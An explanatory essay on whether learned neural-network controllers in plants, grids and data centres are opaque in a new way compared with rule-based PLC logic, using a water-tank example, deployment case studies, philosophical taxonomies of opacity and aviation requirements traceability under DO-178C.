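# Do learned controllers add a new kind of opacity to rule-based automation?

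## Rule-based and learned controllers

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical process and sets actuators such as valves, breakers or aircraft control surfaces. Controllers handle much of the routine operation of power grids, waterworks, chemical plants and aircraft. Most are rule-based, meaning that people wrote their logic as explicit conditions, formulas and thresholds. In a learned controller, the mapping from measurements to actions comes from training on data or in simulation instead of being written by people.

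Learned controllers have a reputation for opacity. Engineers can watch one run well for months and still be unable to say why it opened a valve at a particular moment. But rule-based automation has also long puzzled the people who work with it, so it is an open question whether learned controllers add a new kind of opacity to industrial control or more of a kind that plants already had.

### Six rules for a tank

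Picture a water tank that supplies a small town. Water leaves as people open their taps, and one variable-speed pump refills the tank. The controller has to keep the tank from running dry or overflowing. In an ordinary water works this job falls to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs most plant and machine logic. A PLC works in a loop. It reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom, sets its outputs and starts again, many times a second. The program for the tank could be as short as this, with the first rule that applies settling the matter:

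1. If the level reading is outside the sensor's possible range, stop the pump and sound an alarm.
2. If the level is above 95%, stop the pump and sound an alarm.
3. If the pump stopped less than ten minutes ago, keep it stopped.
4. If the level is below 40%, run the pump at full speed.
5. If the level is above 80%, stop the pump.
6. Otherwise, leave the pump as it is.

Rule 3 protects the motor, which overheats if it starts too often. Rule 6 uses hysteresis to keep the pump from switching on and off repeatedly around a single threshold. A pump that came on at 39% runs until the level passes 80%, then stays off until the level drops below 40% again. If the pump is running when the level is 62%, that is because the level fell below 40% some time ago and has not passed 80% since.

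Many real control loops use a formula instead of thresholds like the tank's. The standard choice is the PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which computes its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. People choose the formula and usually tune its coefficients by hand, so a PID controller is rule-based too. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most data centres still cool their servers this way.

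### The same tank with a neural network

Now put a neural network in charge of the pump. It has four inputs: the tank level, the outflow, the pump's present speed and the current price of electricity. Its one output is the pump speed for the next few minutes. Between them sit two hidden layers of 64 units each. A unit in the first hidden layer multiplies each of the four inputs by a number of its own, adds the results together with one further number (an offset), and passes the sum through a simple fixed curve, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The second layer does the same with the 64 results of the first, and the output unit combines the 64 results of the second. In symbols:

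h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁)  
h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂)  
pump speed = w₃·h₂ + b₃

Here x is the list of four inputs and f is the fixed curve. The multipliers (W₁, W₂, w₃) and offsets (b₁, b₂, b₃) are the network's weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and they determine the network's behaviour.

| Layer | Multipliers | Offsets | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | 4 × 64 = 256 | 64 | 320 |
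| Second hidden layer | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
| Output | 64 × 1 = 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Total | 4,416 | 129 | 4,545 |

Both versions of the controller carry out a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. In the first version the policy is the six rules, and in the second it is the function fixed by the 4,545 weights. At a level of 62% the network might give a speed of 37%. An engineer could print the weights and redo the calculation by hand, but no line of the printout would correspond to rule 5. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Zednik (2019) points out that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environment, but typically not the final values of the weights.

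### Training and retraining

The weights can be learned from examples. Suppose the water works has a year of logs from a skilled operator who ran the pump by hand. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output with what the operator did in the same situation, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes through the logs, the network imitates the operator, including the operator's bad habits.

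The other common way is by reward, which is the method of reinforcement learning. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, set out the usual formalism. At each time step t the process is in a state sₜ, the controller takes an action aₜ, and a reward function R(sₜ, aₜ) scores the result with a single number. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)], over some planning horizon. For the tank, a designer might write:

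reward = − (electricity cost) − 10 × (percentage points outside the 40–80% band) − 2 × (1 if the pump has just started)

The 10 and the 2 are the designer's judgement of how much a low tank or an extra start matters relative to money. Real reward functions are similar. Zhan and colleagues penalised the cube of each fan's speed (because a fan's power draw grows with the cube), the opening of each water valve, and air temperatures above set thresholds, with four coefficients to balance the terms. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for a factory heating network that adds operating costs to penalties for temperature deviations and for switching equipment on. The system's designers used the existing rule-based controller as a reference when setting the size of the penalties.

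Reinforcement learning needs trial and error, and no water utility will let a partly trained controller experiment on a town's supply. Designers therefore usually train controllers in a simulator. The simulator for the heating network took a lot of work to build, and after calibration its energy totals over two days still differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Zhan and colleagues trained on logs from the data centre's existing controllers instead of using a simulator, and their training objective penalised the policy for straying far from the logged actions.

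Plants also change as equipment wears, owners add machines, and energy tariffs shift. Someone can update the six rules by editing a threshold. According to Lademann and colleagues, the designers of a network may have to adapt the simulator and retrain the network, which generally includes a new search for good training settings. Retraining replaces the old weights with new ones.

A controller's weights may stay fixed or change while it operates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, distinguishes "learned" systems, which are static in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting. Developers train a learned system offline and establish its safety before use. They may collect data in operation and train an update, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. A learning system changes too continuously for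 anyone to qualify each version, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic.

Descriptions of reinforcement learning often blur this distinction. The trade magazine article *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (Electronic Design, 2026) says continuous updating distinguishes these controllers from classical ones, but it also reports that most industrial deployments use offline training, extensive validation and only limited online learning. The network in the tank example is a learned system, with 4,545 weights that stay fixed until somebody installs new ones.

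### Where learned controllers run in late 2026

A purification tower at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene for synthetic rubber, comes close to the tank example. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the tower's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (Control Global, 2026), a conference report produced with support from the supplier, Yokogawa, describes how a learned controller took over. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data, and retrained it when they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, it ran the valves directly for 35 days without a manual takeover.

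Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March 2023 that the controller had been formally adopted after a field test of almost a year, and according to the 2026 report it has been in operation for more than four years. ENEOS credits it with cutting steam use by about 40% compared with manual control, but that figure doesn't show how it would compare with a good set of rules. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the case, said, "The AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrain the controller's outputs, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (logic that forces equipment into a safe state) remain active, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control.

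The same algorithm is used on a larger scale in Saudi Arabia. On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers were directly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Here too, engineers first trained the controllers in a simulator, and they connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. The company reported early reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Fadhili counts as live control, but its public record is much shorter than Yokkaichi's.

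Learned controllers have their longest history in data-centre cooling. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes the networks predicted the energy use of different combinations of actions, and the system selected the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints, with on-site rules as a backup. More recently, according to the supplier, FLUIX AI (2026), the TenHats data centre in Tennessee has contracted to keep a learned controller running its cooling continuously, within guardrails that its operators approve. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds such systems increasingly common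 but warns that the reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites.

Trials provide more detail, partly because researchers publish their comparisons with rule-based control. Zhan and colleagues ran their controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in a working commercial data centre in China. The operator first let them control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all 11. Relative to the servers' energy use, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than under PID control, and temperatures stayed within the limits.

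In the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, a learned controller overrides the supervisory rules on a PLC. Lower-level PLC logic still sequences the pumps and valves, and the supervisory rules take back control whenever the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller cost less than the rules, at 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real system, it cost slightly more (8.6 against 8.3 cents), and its deviation from the target supply temperature was about three times as large. It also kept one of the two combined heat and power units switched off the whole time, which was very different from how the rules ran them. Lademann and colleagues expect that such unfamiliar behaviour could make operators less willing to accept a controller, even one that performs well. Three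 days at one site are too few to show which approach is better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about simulated savings.

Proportional–integral loops (PID without the derivative term) still dominate control in wastewater treatment. *Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* describes a trial of autonomous aeration at a full-scale plant and notes that few such demonstrations exist. Its method is a borderline case of learning because it uses a technique inspired by reinforcement learning to compute a policy from a mathematical model of the plant.

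In what transmission grid operators and their research partners have published, people still stand between the learned system and the switches. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for control-room staff. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on grids, railways and air traffic, presents AI as decision support, with humans remaining accountable. Reinforcement learning for the grid itself takes place largely in simulation. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a benchmark for it built on a platform from the French operator RTE. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, moved closer to practice by showing operators proposed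 switching plans and asking whether they would carry them out and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into explicit constraints, which are in effect new rules.

At Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Darmstadt, the learned part sits inside a larger conventional control system. An engineer installing the tank network would probably do the same, leaving rules 1 to 3 on the PLC and replacing only rules 4 to 6 with the network.

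### Opaque to whom

Whether a controller is opaque depends on who is looking at it. Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. On this definition, the six rules can be transparent to the engineer who wrote them but opaque to the night-shift operator, and ten years later they can be opaque to the engineer too. Which elements matter also depends on the person's job, and for many people a list of weights would be the wrong thing to know even if they could absorb it.

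Four people have a stake in the tank. The designer must show that the controller does what the water works ordered. The maintenance engineer must be able to adapt the controller to a bigger pump without breaking anything else. If the tank overflows, an accident investigator must find out why the pump kept running. The operator needs to know what the pump will do next and whether to take over. Zednik borrows a similar list of roles from earlier work on machine learning. That list groups the people who maintain a system with those who create it, but in a plant it makes sense to separate them, because the maintenance engineer often inherits a stranger's work.

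People who see a new kind of opacity in learned controllers point to several losses. Whoever wrote rule 3 to protect the motor could have noted that reason beside it, but no one gave any single weight a purpose, and the FAA's roadmap accepts that engineers cannot trace such weights to higher-level requirements. Anyone can read the six rules in a minute, while reading the network's 4,545 weights would tell them almost nothing. A reader can understand rule 3 without knowing rule 5, but the weights produce the network's output together. Changing 80% to 75% in rule 5 affects what the pump does between those two levels, whereas retraining the network might change the pump's behaviour anywhere. After an overflow, an investigator can go down the list of rules and find the one that kept the pump running, but the network has no such list.

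Sceptics can accept nearly all of this for a tank with six rules but deny that it applies to a real plant. A plant's logic may contain thousands of rules, many written by contractors who left long ago, and the sceptics say hardly anyone reads it. Some of it is unavailable to read, since manufacturers often do not provide detailed information about the control logic inside their equipment, as Lademann and colleagues note. If the sceptics are right, the maintenance engineer, the investigator and the operator already did not understand the rule-based logic, and only the designer loses much understanding when a trained network replaces it.

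## What would make an opacity new in kind

Someone who calls learned controllers opaque in a new way may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that learned controllers are harder to understand than rule-based ones that do the same job, which is a difference in degree. To test this, researchers could give engineers either the six tank rules or the tank network's weights, describe a series of situations, and record how long the engineers take to predict what the pump will do and how often they are wrong. They could then repeat the test with larger and larger rule-based programs. If engineers do as badly with ten thousand rules as with the network, the network's opacity differs from that of the six rules only in degree, as a large rule-based program's does.

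The claim that learned controllers add a new kind of opacity is stronger than the claim that they add more of the same kind. It implies that they lack something written rules have, which even a reader with unlimited time would not find. Showing that readers are slow or make mistakes does not support this claim. Its defenders have to name a fact that matters for explaining the controller, and show that written rules provide it and weights don't. They also have to show this for a network small enough to read in one sitting, because otherwise size alone could explain the difference.

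Learned controllers may also change the distribution of understanding in a plant, because they may be opaque to people who found the rules clear. To find out, researchers would have to test how well the designer, the maintenance engineer, the investigator and the operator each understand the controller, before and after a network replaces the rules at the same plant. They would need to report the four results separately, since an average could hide a large loss of understanding for one of them.

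Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, give reasons to take distribution seriously. They object that researchers on explainable AI often treat rule-based systems as the standard of transparency. They point out that computational neuroscientists who study vision find neural networks more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism.

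### A reader with unlimited time

In the second part of his definition of opacity, Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements that matter. This sounds like a test for a difference in kind, but Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, warns against reading too much into "essentially". The word refers to the limits of actual people in actual circumstances, not to how the process would look to a different sort of reader. A PLC program too long for anyone to take in is therefore essentially opaque to humans, even if humans wrote every line of it.

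Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, add a stricter notion. With p for the process, X for the reader and t for the time, it compares with essential opacity like this:

- p is essentially opaque to X if, at every t, there is some fact that matters for explaining p and that X does not know.
- p is fundamentally opaque if this holds for every X.

The software that simulates particle collisions for the ATLAS experiment at CERN runs to about a million lines, and presumably nobody will ever review all of it. Laplace's demon, an intelligence that the mathematician Laplace imagined in 1814, could review it all because its powers of calculation vastly exceed any human's. It could also work through a neural network and the algorithm that trained it. Boge and Grünke call both opacities contingent because they depend on the reader's limits.

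The demon would know what the pump will do in every situation under either version of the tank controller, so the two versions don't differ in kind in their behaviour alone. But working through every step isn't the same as understanding, and Boge and Grünke accept that the demon might execute an algorithm without immediately gaining insight into it. Whatever written rules have that weights lack must therefore concern something other than behaviour, perhaps how the controller came to be the way it is, what its parts stand for, or what they are for.

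### Four classifications

In 2016 Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at scale. The first two have long existed in industrial plants. A supplier can lock its control code, and an operator who cannot read PLC code gains nothing from an unlocked copy. Machine learning brings in the third. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Creel, quotes Burrell's description of a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. That mismatch could be new in a plant, but it is partly a fact about humans, and a demon without human limits on reasoning would not face it.

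Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. An engineer has it if she knows that the tank controller fills the tank when it is low, stops when it is high and rests the motor for ten minutes. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, including where the PLC program stores the time of the last stop. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data, such as what the controller did last Tuesday, when the level sensor was reading 3% too high.

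Written code can fail at each level. Climate models accumulate kludges, local fixes that make a program work but have no principled reason behind them, and after enough of these nobody can say exactly which algorithm the program carries out. Errors can also go unnoticed in code that a whole field uses. Creel describes how scientists found previously unknown coding errors in this way, by running the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages and comparing the results.

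According to Creel, a small neural network lacks functional transparency because an observer can trace the response of every unit and still not know why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, reads her account as denying networks structural transparency too, because nobody can see how the weights carry out what the network has learned. On either reading, the network belongs in the same category as a heavily patched PLC program. But the patched program probably began with a clear plan that the patches then obscured, while nobody ever wrote such a plan for the network.

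The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how training changes a network in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. Suppose electricity is expensive in the early evening, when people come home and open their taps. The tank network might have learned to use a high price as a sign that outflow is about to rise. None of its weights would be labelled to show this, whereas an engineer who wrote a rule about the price would know what she meant by it.

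Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks, which makes his classification the friendliest of the four to a new kind. His earlier paper with Grünke describes much the same two dimensions but finds precedents for both. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula that fitted the spectral lines of hydrogen, and nobody could explain why it worked until quantum theory arrived decades later. Plants have their own small versions of this, such as PID coefficients that an engineer found by trial and error and keeps because they work. (The labels need some care. Greif uses how-opacity for ignorance of how the finished model operates, instead of how training produced it.)

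*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) gives the fourth classification. A network has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to its output, and training-opacity if they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Inference-opacity applies to both rules and networks. The six tank rules had no training, so training-opacity has no exact equivalent for them. The closest is not knowing how the engineers chose 40% and 80%.

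### The argument for a new kind

The case for novelty draws on points that Creel, Duede and the philosopher John Zerilli have made, though none of them puts it in exactly this form:

1. To explain what a controller does, a person needs more than a list of its steps. The steps have to mean something in terms of the plant.
2. The parts of a written program do mean something in terms of the plant, because their authors wrote them about levels, pumps and alarms.
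3. Weights have no such meaning. Nobody wrote them, and training adjusts them only to improve the final output.
4. More reading would not help, because the missing meaning is not there to be found.
5. Learned controllers are therefore opaque in a way that rule-based controllers are not, whatever the size of either.

Duede comes close to premise 3. He grants that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect every weight, but says that people generally cannot interpret those weights in terms of what the network models. Zerilli distinguishes fathomable models, which a person can take in all at once, from intelligible ones, which a person can inspect part by part. A very long list of rules is intelligible but not fathomable, and Zerilli says a deep network is neither.

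Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can understand a system without following its mechanism, which could challenge premise 1. They can look at what its designers wanted, what trade-offs they made and how they tested it, and they can compare its inputs with its outputs and their consequences. That may be enough for a designer who has to show that the tank controller meets the order. It is less useful to a maintenance engineer who wants to know what will happen with a bigger pump, or to an investigator who has to explain a particular overflow.

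Premise 2 holds for the six tank rules but is too strong for programs in general. Programs can contain kludges, which by definition have no principled reason behind them. For example, a PLC program might contain a flag that somebody added years ago to silence an alarm during start-up, and three other rules might now depend on it. A safer premise would be that written rules usually started out with a meaning.

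Against premise 3, Søgaard argues that hidden units are no stranger than the compound quantities that people use all the time. Mass is the product of volume and density, and nobody finds it mysterious. A tiny network makes the same point. Boge and Grünke describe one with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units. With suitable weights it computes

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

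The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, and the other responds only when both inputs are on. Training could have produced these weights without anyone intending them, and a reader can still say what each unit does. So learned weights can have a meaning, although most weights in larger networks may not.

Premise 4 depends partly on how much structure interpretability researchers can recover from real networks, and partly on what "meaning" is. If meaning is a pattern in the controller's behaviour, such as treating a high price as a warning of rising demand, the demon could find it by searching. If meaning is a purpose, such as protecting the motor, the demon would find none in the individual weights because nobody gave them one. But the text of rule 3, which keeps the pump stopped for ten minutes, doesn't contain its purpose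 either. A reader has to learn that from a comment, a document or the engineer who wrote the rule.

### Size, choice and secrecy

Søgaard argues most systematically that the difference is one of degree. He takes models that everyone finds clear, such as a small decision tree, and adds properties of deep networks to them one at a time. If the model turns opaque, the added property is a source of opacity.

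Three of Søgaard's five candidate sources of opacity do not make a model opaque by themselves. A small model stays clear even if it uses continuous numbers, responds nonlinearly or contains intermediate variables with no direct counterpart in the world. People can follow simple tax systems, for example, though these are nonlinear. Size does cause inference-opacity, because nobody can follow millions of nested conditions. Training that depends on the order of the examples causes training-opacity, unless the algorithm guarantees the same result for every order. Søgaard proposes as a bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, and he concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them.

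One problem with this argument is that almost any counterexample can be attributed to size. If a critic says that a long chain of simple nonlinear units is unreadable, Søgaard can answer that the chain is long. Yet he concedes in a footnote that some parameters play more complex roles than others, and that a product of shifted sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers. Two controllers with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to read. In the tank network, 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 paths lead from an input to the output, and all of them feed the same sum. A program with 4,545 rules could be far less entangled. Showing that size is enough for opacity also doesn't rule out other sufficient causes, and Søgaard says he has no proof that there are none.

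Søgaard's account of training-opacity makes it seem curable. The order of the examples contributes to the opacity because developers usually don't record it, so a water works that stored its data, the starting weights and the order could replay the whole training run. It is less clear what the replay would explain. By his count, a summary of the training history has to cover at least m × n² interactions for m batches of data and n weights, which is about 200 billion for the tank network and 10,000 batches.

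Boge and Grünke call the opacity of training "different in kind" from the opacity of a complicated simulation, because scientists tune a simulation themselves, step by step, but leave the tuning in machine learning to an algorithm whose steps are invisible in the finished network. This is probably the closest anyone in this debate comes to identifying a new kind of opacity on grounds other than size. Even so, they treat this opacity as continuous with that of other scientific instruments, whose exact workings physicists often don't know.

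Søgaard also points out that the alternative to a network is often a person, and people are opaque too. A doctor may not know what really led her to a diagnosis, and nobody can print out her reasoning, whereas every step of a network's calculation is available. The comparison is fair at Yokkaichi, where the learned controller took over from operators who adjusted the valves by hand. But it doesn't help decide whether a network that replaces rules is more opaque than those rules.

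Kroll disputes the idea of inscrutability for a different reason. He argues that people who say nobody can understand a system overlook those who built it and decided to use it. These people judged the system fit for a purpose, so they must have had reasons, which others can demand to see. He cites aviation as a field where very complex systems still come with robust guarantees. He accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, but regards that as a barrier people choose to create, and he calls using inadequate technology malpractice.

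Suppose the water works knows all this and installs the tank network anyway. Its managers are responsible for choosing the opacity, but their choice doesn't make the network easier to understand. If they could have avoided the opacity only by keeping the rules, then the rules had an advantage. The managers might also have based their decision entirely on statistical evidence that the network held the level between 40% and 80% through a year of simulated demand. That evidence could justify installing the network, but an investigator couldn't use it to explain why the tank overflowed on a particular night.

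Kroll's argument is stronger for written software, where people could often have prevented the opacity by documenting what they did, though many don't. *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (Hinsen, 2023) observes that detailed specifications of what software should do are rare even outside science, because their cost limits them to particularly critical applications. Where a supplier has such documents and the utility does not, the opacity comes from the relationship between them, as Kroll thinks it always does. His argument fits the claim about distribution much better than the claim about kind.

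Ordinary software may even hide more from outsiders than a trained model does. An outsider who wants to criticise a large control program has to understand both programming and the plant, while the programmers who wrote it already understand it. But a network's weights mean little even to the people who trained it. Their advantage over outsiders is mostly that they know which data they used, which inputs they gave the network and which type of model they picked, and a regulator could make them disclose all of that.

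But the gap is narrower largely because the insiders know less. When rule 3 puzzled the night-shift operator, she could phone the engineer who wrote it. If the engineer who trained the network can't answer her question either, they are more equal, but she is worse off. Suppliers may also guard a simulator or plant data as closely as code. If this argument is right about who knows what, it supports an unexpected version of the distribution claim, in which the experts lose the most.

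### Three hard cases

A decision tree with a million branches could control the pump. Every branch would consist of plain conditions on the level, the outflow, the pump's speed and the price. Reading the branches at one per second would take more than eleven days without a break, and nobody would remember the first thousand by the end. The tree would be inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition, although it would contain only if-then rules. So rules can be opaque to human readers in the same way as large networks.

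The tree still has an advantage in explaining a single decision. If it is balanced, each situation passes through only about 20 yes-or-no questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. After an overflow, an investigator could write those 20 answers on one page, whereas with the tank network she would have to start from 4,545 weights. Søgaard's definition doesn't capture this difference because it concerns explanations "in general". One path may be all the investigator needs, even though Creel is right that following it doesn't make the whole program transparent.

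It also matters where the tree came from. Engineers could have written it over several decades, or an algorithm could have fitted it to the operators' logs in an afternoon. The fitted tree is a learned controller, and nobody had a reason for any of its thresholds, but its branches are just as readable as if engineers had written them. People who talk about "black boxes" tend to confuse whether a person can read a controller with whether a person wrote it.

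Now take a network with only two weights, which training adjusted on a shuffled set of examples:

pump speed = w₂ · max(0, w₁ · (100 − level))

If both weights are positive, the pump's speed is their product times the fraction of the tank that is empty. With a product of 0.8 and a level of 62%, the pump runs at about 30%. An engineer can see at once what this controller will do in every situation, and might mistake it for a proportional controller tuned by hand.

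Søgaard says that two-parameter networks remain training-opaque, because many examples affected each weight in an order that nobody recorded. Depending on the random start and the order of the examples, training this network might have produced weights of 2 and 0.4 or weights of 0.5 and 1.6, but the pump behaves identically in both cases because the product is 0.8. The start and the order may also have shifted the product slightly, to 0.79 or 0.81. The colleague who tuned a proportional controller by hand probably didn't record every value she tried either. On Humphreys's definition, a system is opaque only if the unknown facts matter for explaining it, and probably nobody at the water works would need the details of the training history.

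The last case is the original tank network rewritten exactly as if-then rules. Søgaard, citing a 2022 paper by Caglar Aytekin, notes that people can generally translate neural networks into decision trees. The translation is easy to picture if the fixed curve in each hidden unit turns negative values into zero, because each unit is then either off or passing its sum through unchanged. For each combination of on and off units among the 128, the network reduces to a single linear formula in the four inputs. A rule in the translated program would list up to 128 conditions of the form "0.31 × level − 1.72 × outflow + 0.05 × price is above 4.4", and then give a formula for the pump speed.

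There would be many of these rules. With four inputs, the 64 units of the first layer can divide the possible situations into at most 679,121 regions, and the second layer can divide each region into at most 679,121 smaller ones. The upper limit is therefore about 460 billion rules, though a real network would need far fewer. Rules can also be translated into a network. If the units can switch abruptly, an engineer could set the weights of a small network by hand so that it carries out rules 4 to 6, and she would have a reason for every weight.

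The original six rules are clear because there are few of them, they use quantities that people at the water works care about, and somebody had a reason for each. Their if-then form can't be what makes them clear, because the translated program has the same form and hardly anyone would find it easier to understand than the network, whose behavior it reproduces exactly. A small decision tree fitted to the operators' logs could be just as short and use the same quantities, but nobody would have had a reason for choosing its thresholds. The strongest remaining argument for a difference in kind is therefore that people had reasons for the original rules, though in a real plant the value of those reasons depends on whether anyone wrote them down.

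## Whether the logic traces to a stated intention

Each of the six tank rules is there because somebody wanted it. Avionics engineers check such claims line by line using requirements traceability, meaning documented links from each stated requirement to the code that meets it, and back. The standard that requires it, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and covers software aboard aircraft in the United States and Europe. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and developers have to provide more evidence at the higher levels. A water works doesn't have to follow DO-178C, but the standard is a strict version of the idea that every piece of a program should have a stated reason.

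### One requirement, followed down and back

Suppose the water works had ordered its tank controller to one of the higher levels. The pump's manual warns that the motor overheats if it starts more than six times an hour. From this the engineers write a high-level requirement, HLR-3: "The controller shall prevent frequent starts from overheating the pump motor." Nobody could program directly from that sentence, because it doesn't say how long to wait. The engineers therefore refine it into a low-level requirement. DO-178C defines this, as Aravantinos and Diehl note in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), as a requirement that a programmer can turn into code "without further information". LLR-3.1 reads: "For 600 seconds after the pump stops, the software shall hold the speed command at zero." The PLC code might look like this:

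```
(* LLR-3.1 *)
IF seconds_since_stop < 600 THEN
    speed_command := 0;
```

The comment in the first line is the trace. According to Aravantinos and Diehl, a trace is typically just a comment like this, which an engineer adds by hand. A test completes the chain by stopping the pump, setting the level to 35%, and checking that the command is still zero after 599 seconds and at full speed after 601. An auditor can follow the chain from HLR-3 to the code, or from the number 600 back to the motor.

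Going back from code to requirements exposes stray code. Imagine that the program also contains this line:

```
IF month = 8 THEN stop_level := 90; END_IF;
```

Somebody, perhaps after a dry summer, added a line of code that every August raises the level at which the pump stops. The line has no requirement number above it, and the engineers can find no requirement that mentions the calendar. They can delete the line, or they can write down the requirement it serves and have the safety engineers assess it. If a requirement leads to no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

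DO-178C adds a second check, which helps if someone has put a plausible number above the August line. Engineers write tests from the requirements alone, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. No test sets the date to August, so the measurement shows that the line never ran. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that such a gap can indicate unintended functionality or a shortcoming in the requirements or tests.

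Higher levels require more thorough coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Rule 1, for instance, stops the pump if the level reading is below 0 or above 100, so readings of 105 and 50 are enough. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself, so the engineers need a third reading, such as −5. If a programmer had typed −50 instead of 0, only this third test would reveal the error. The faulty program would treat a broken sensor's −5 as a nearly empty tank and run the pump at full speed.

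### Where the links break

The program that runs the tank network is short, and a programmer can trace every line of it to the network's formula. But the pump's behavior depends on 4,545 numbers stored beside that program. Suppose one of them is −0.38. An engineer could not trace it to a numbered requirement, because nobody chose that value, and it might have been −0.41 if training had stopped a little later.

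The FAA acknowledges that conventional aviation methods "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and that such explanations don't readily extend to AI. It says in its roadmap that when a system learns its function, the links between higher and lower requirements "are broken". EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, made a milder claim in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

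Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as the low-level requirements, since it consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn directly into code. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) takes the same approach for a system aimed at level C. The code then traces easily to the network, but the network doesn't trace to a high-level requirement such as "prevent frequent starts from overheating the pump motor". *Runway Sign Classifier* relies on testing to make up for this. Testing can show that the network as a whole meets the high-level requirements, but not which part of it meets which requirement.

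Weights differ from settings like the 40% and 80% in the rules because a single weight, such as −0.38, has no purpose of its own. Verifying all of the network's behaviour would not change this. DO-178C has a category for files of settings and requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for large networks. The tank network has only four inputs, so a determined team might manage it and would then know what the pump does in every situation.

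Structural coverage is also uninformative for the network. A tester needs at least six test cases to see each of the six rules take effect, because only the first rule that applies is used. A single case at a level of 62% runs the network's whole program, since every input passes through every multiplication. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can reach 100% coverage. Even if the fixed curve contains a decision, such as replacing negative sums with zero, one test will usually produce both outcomes somewhere among the 128 hidden units. The tester could then report full coverage after learning what the pump does in only one situation.

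Researchers have proposed measures that count activity inside the network instead of lines of code run. These could show how much of the network's behaviour the tests had sampled. But an untested region of the network would not be suspicious in the way the August line is, because no region has its own requirement.

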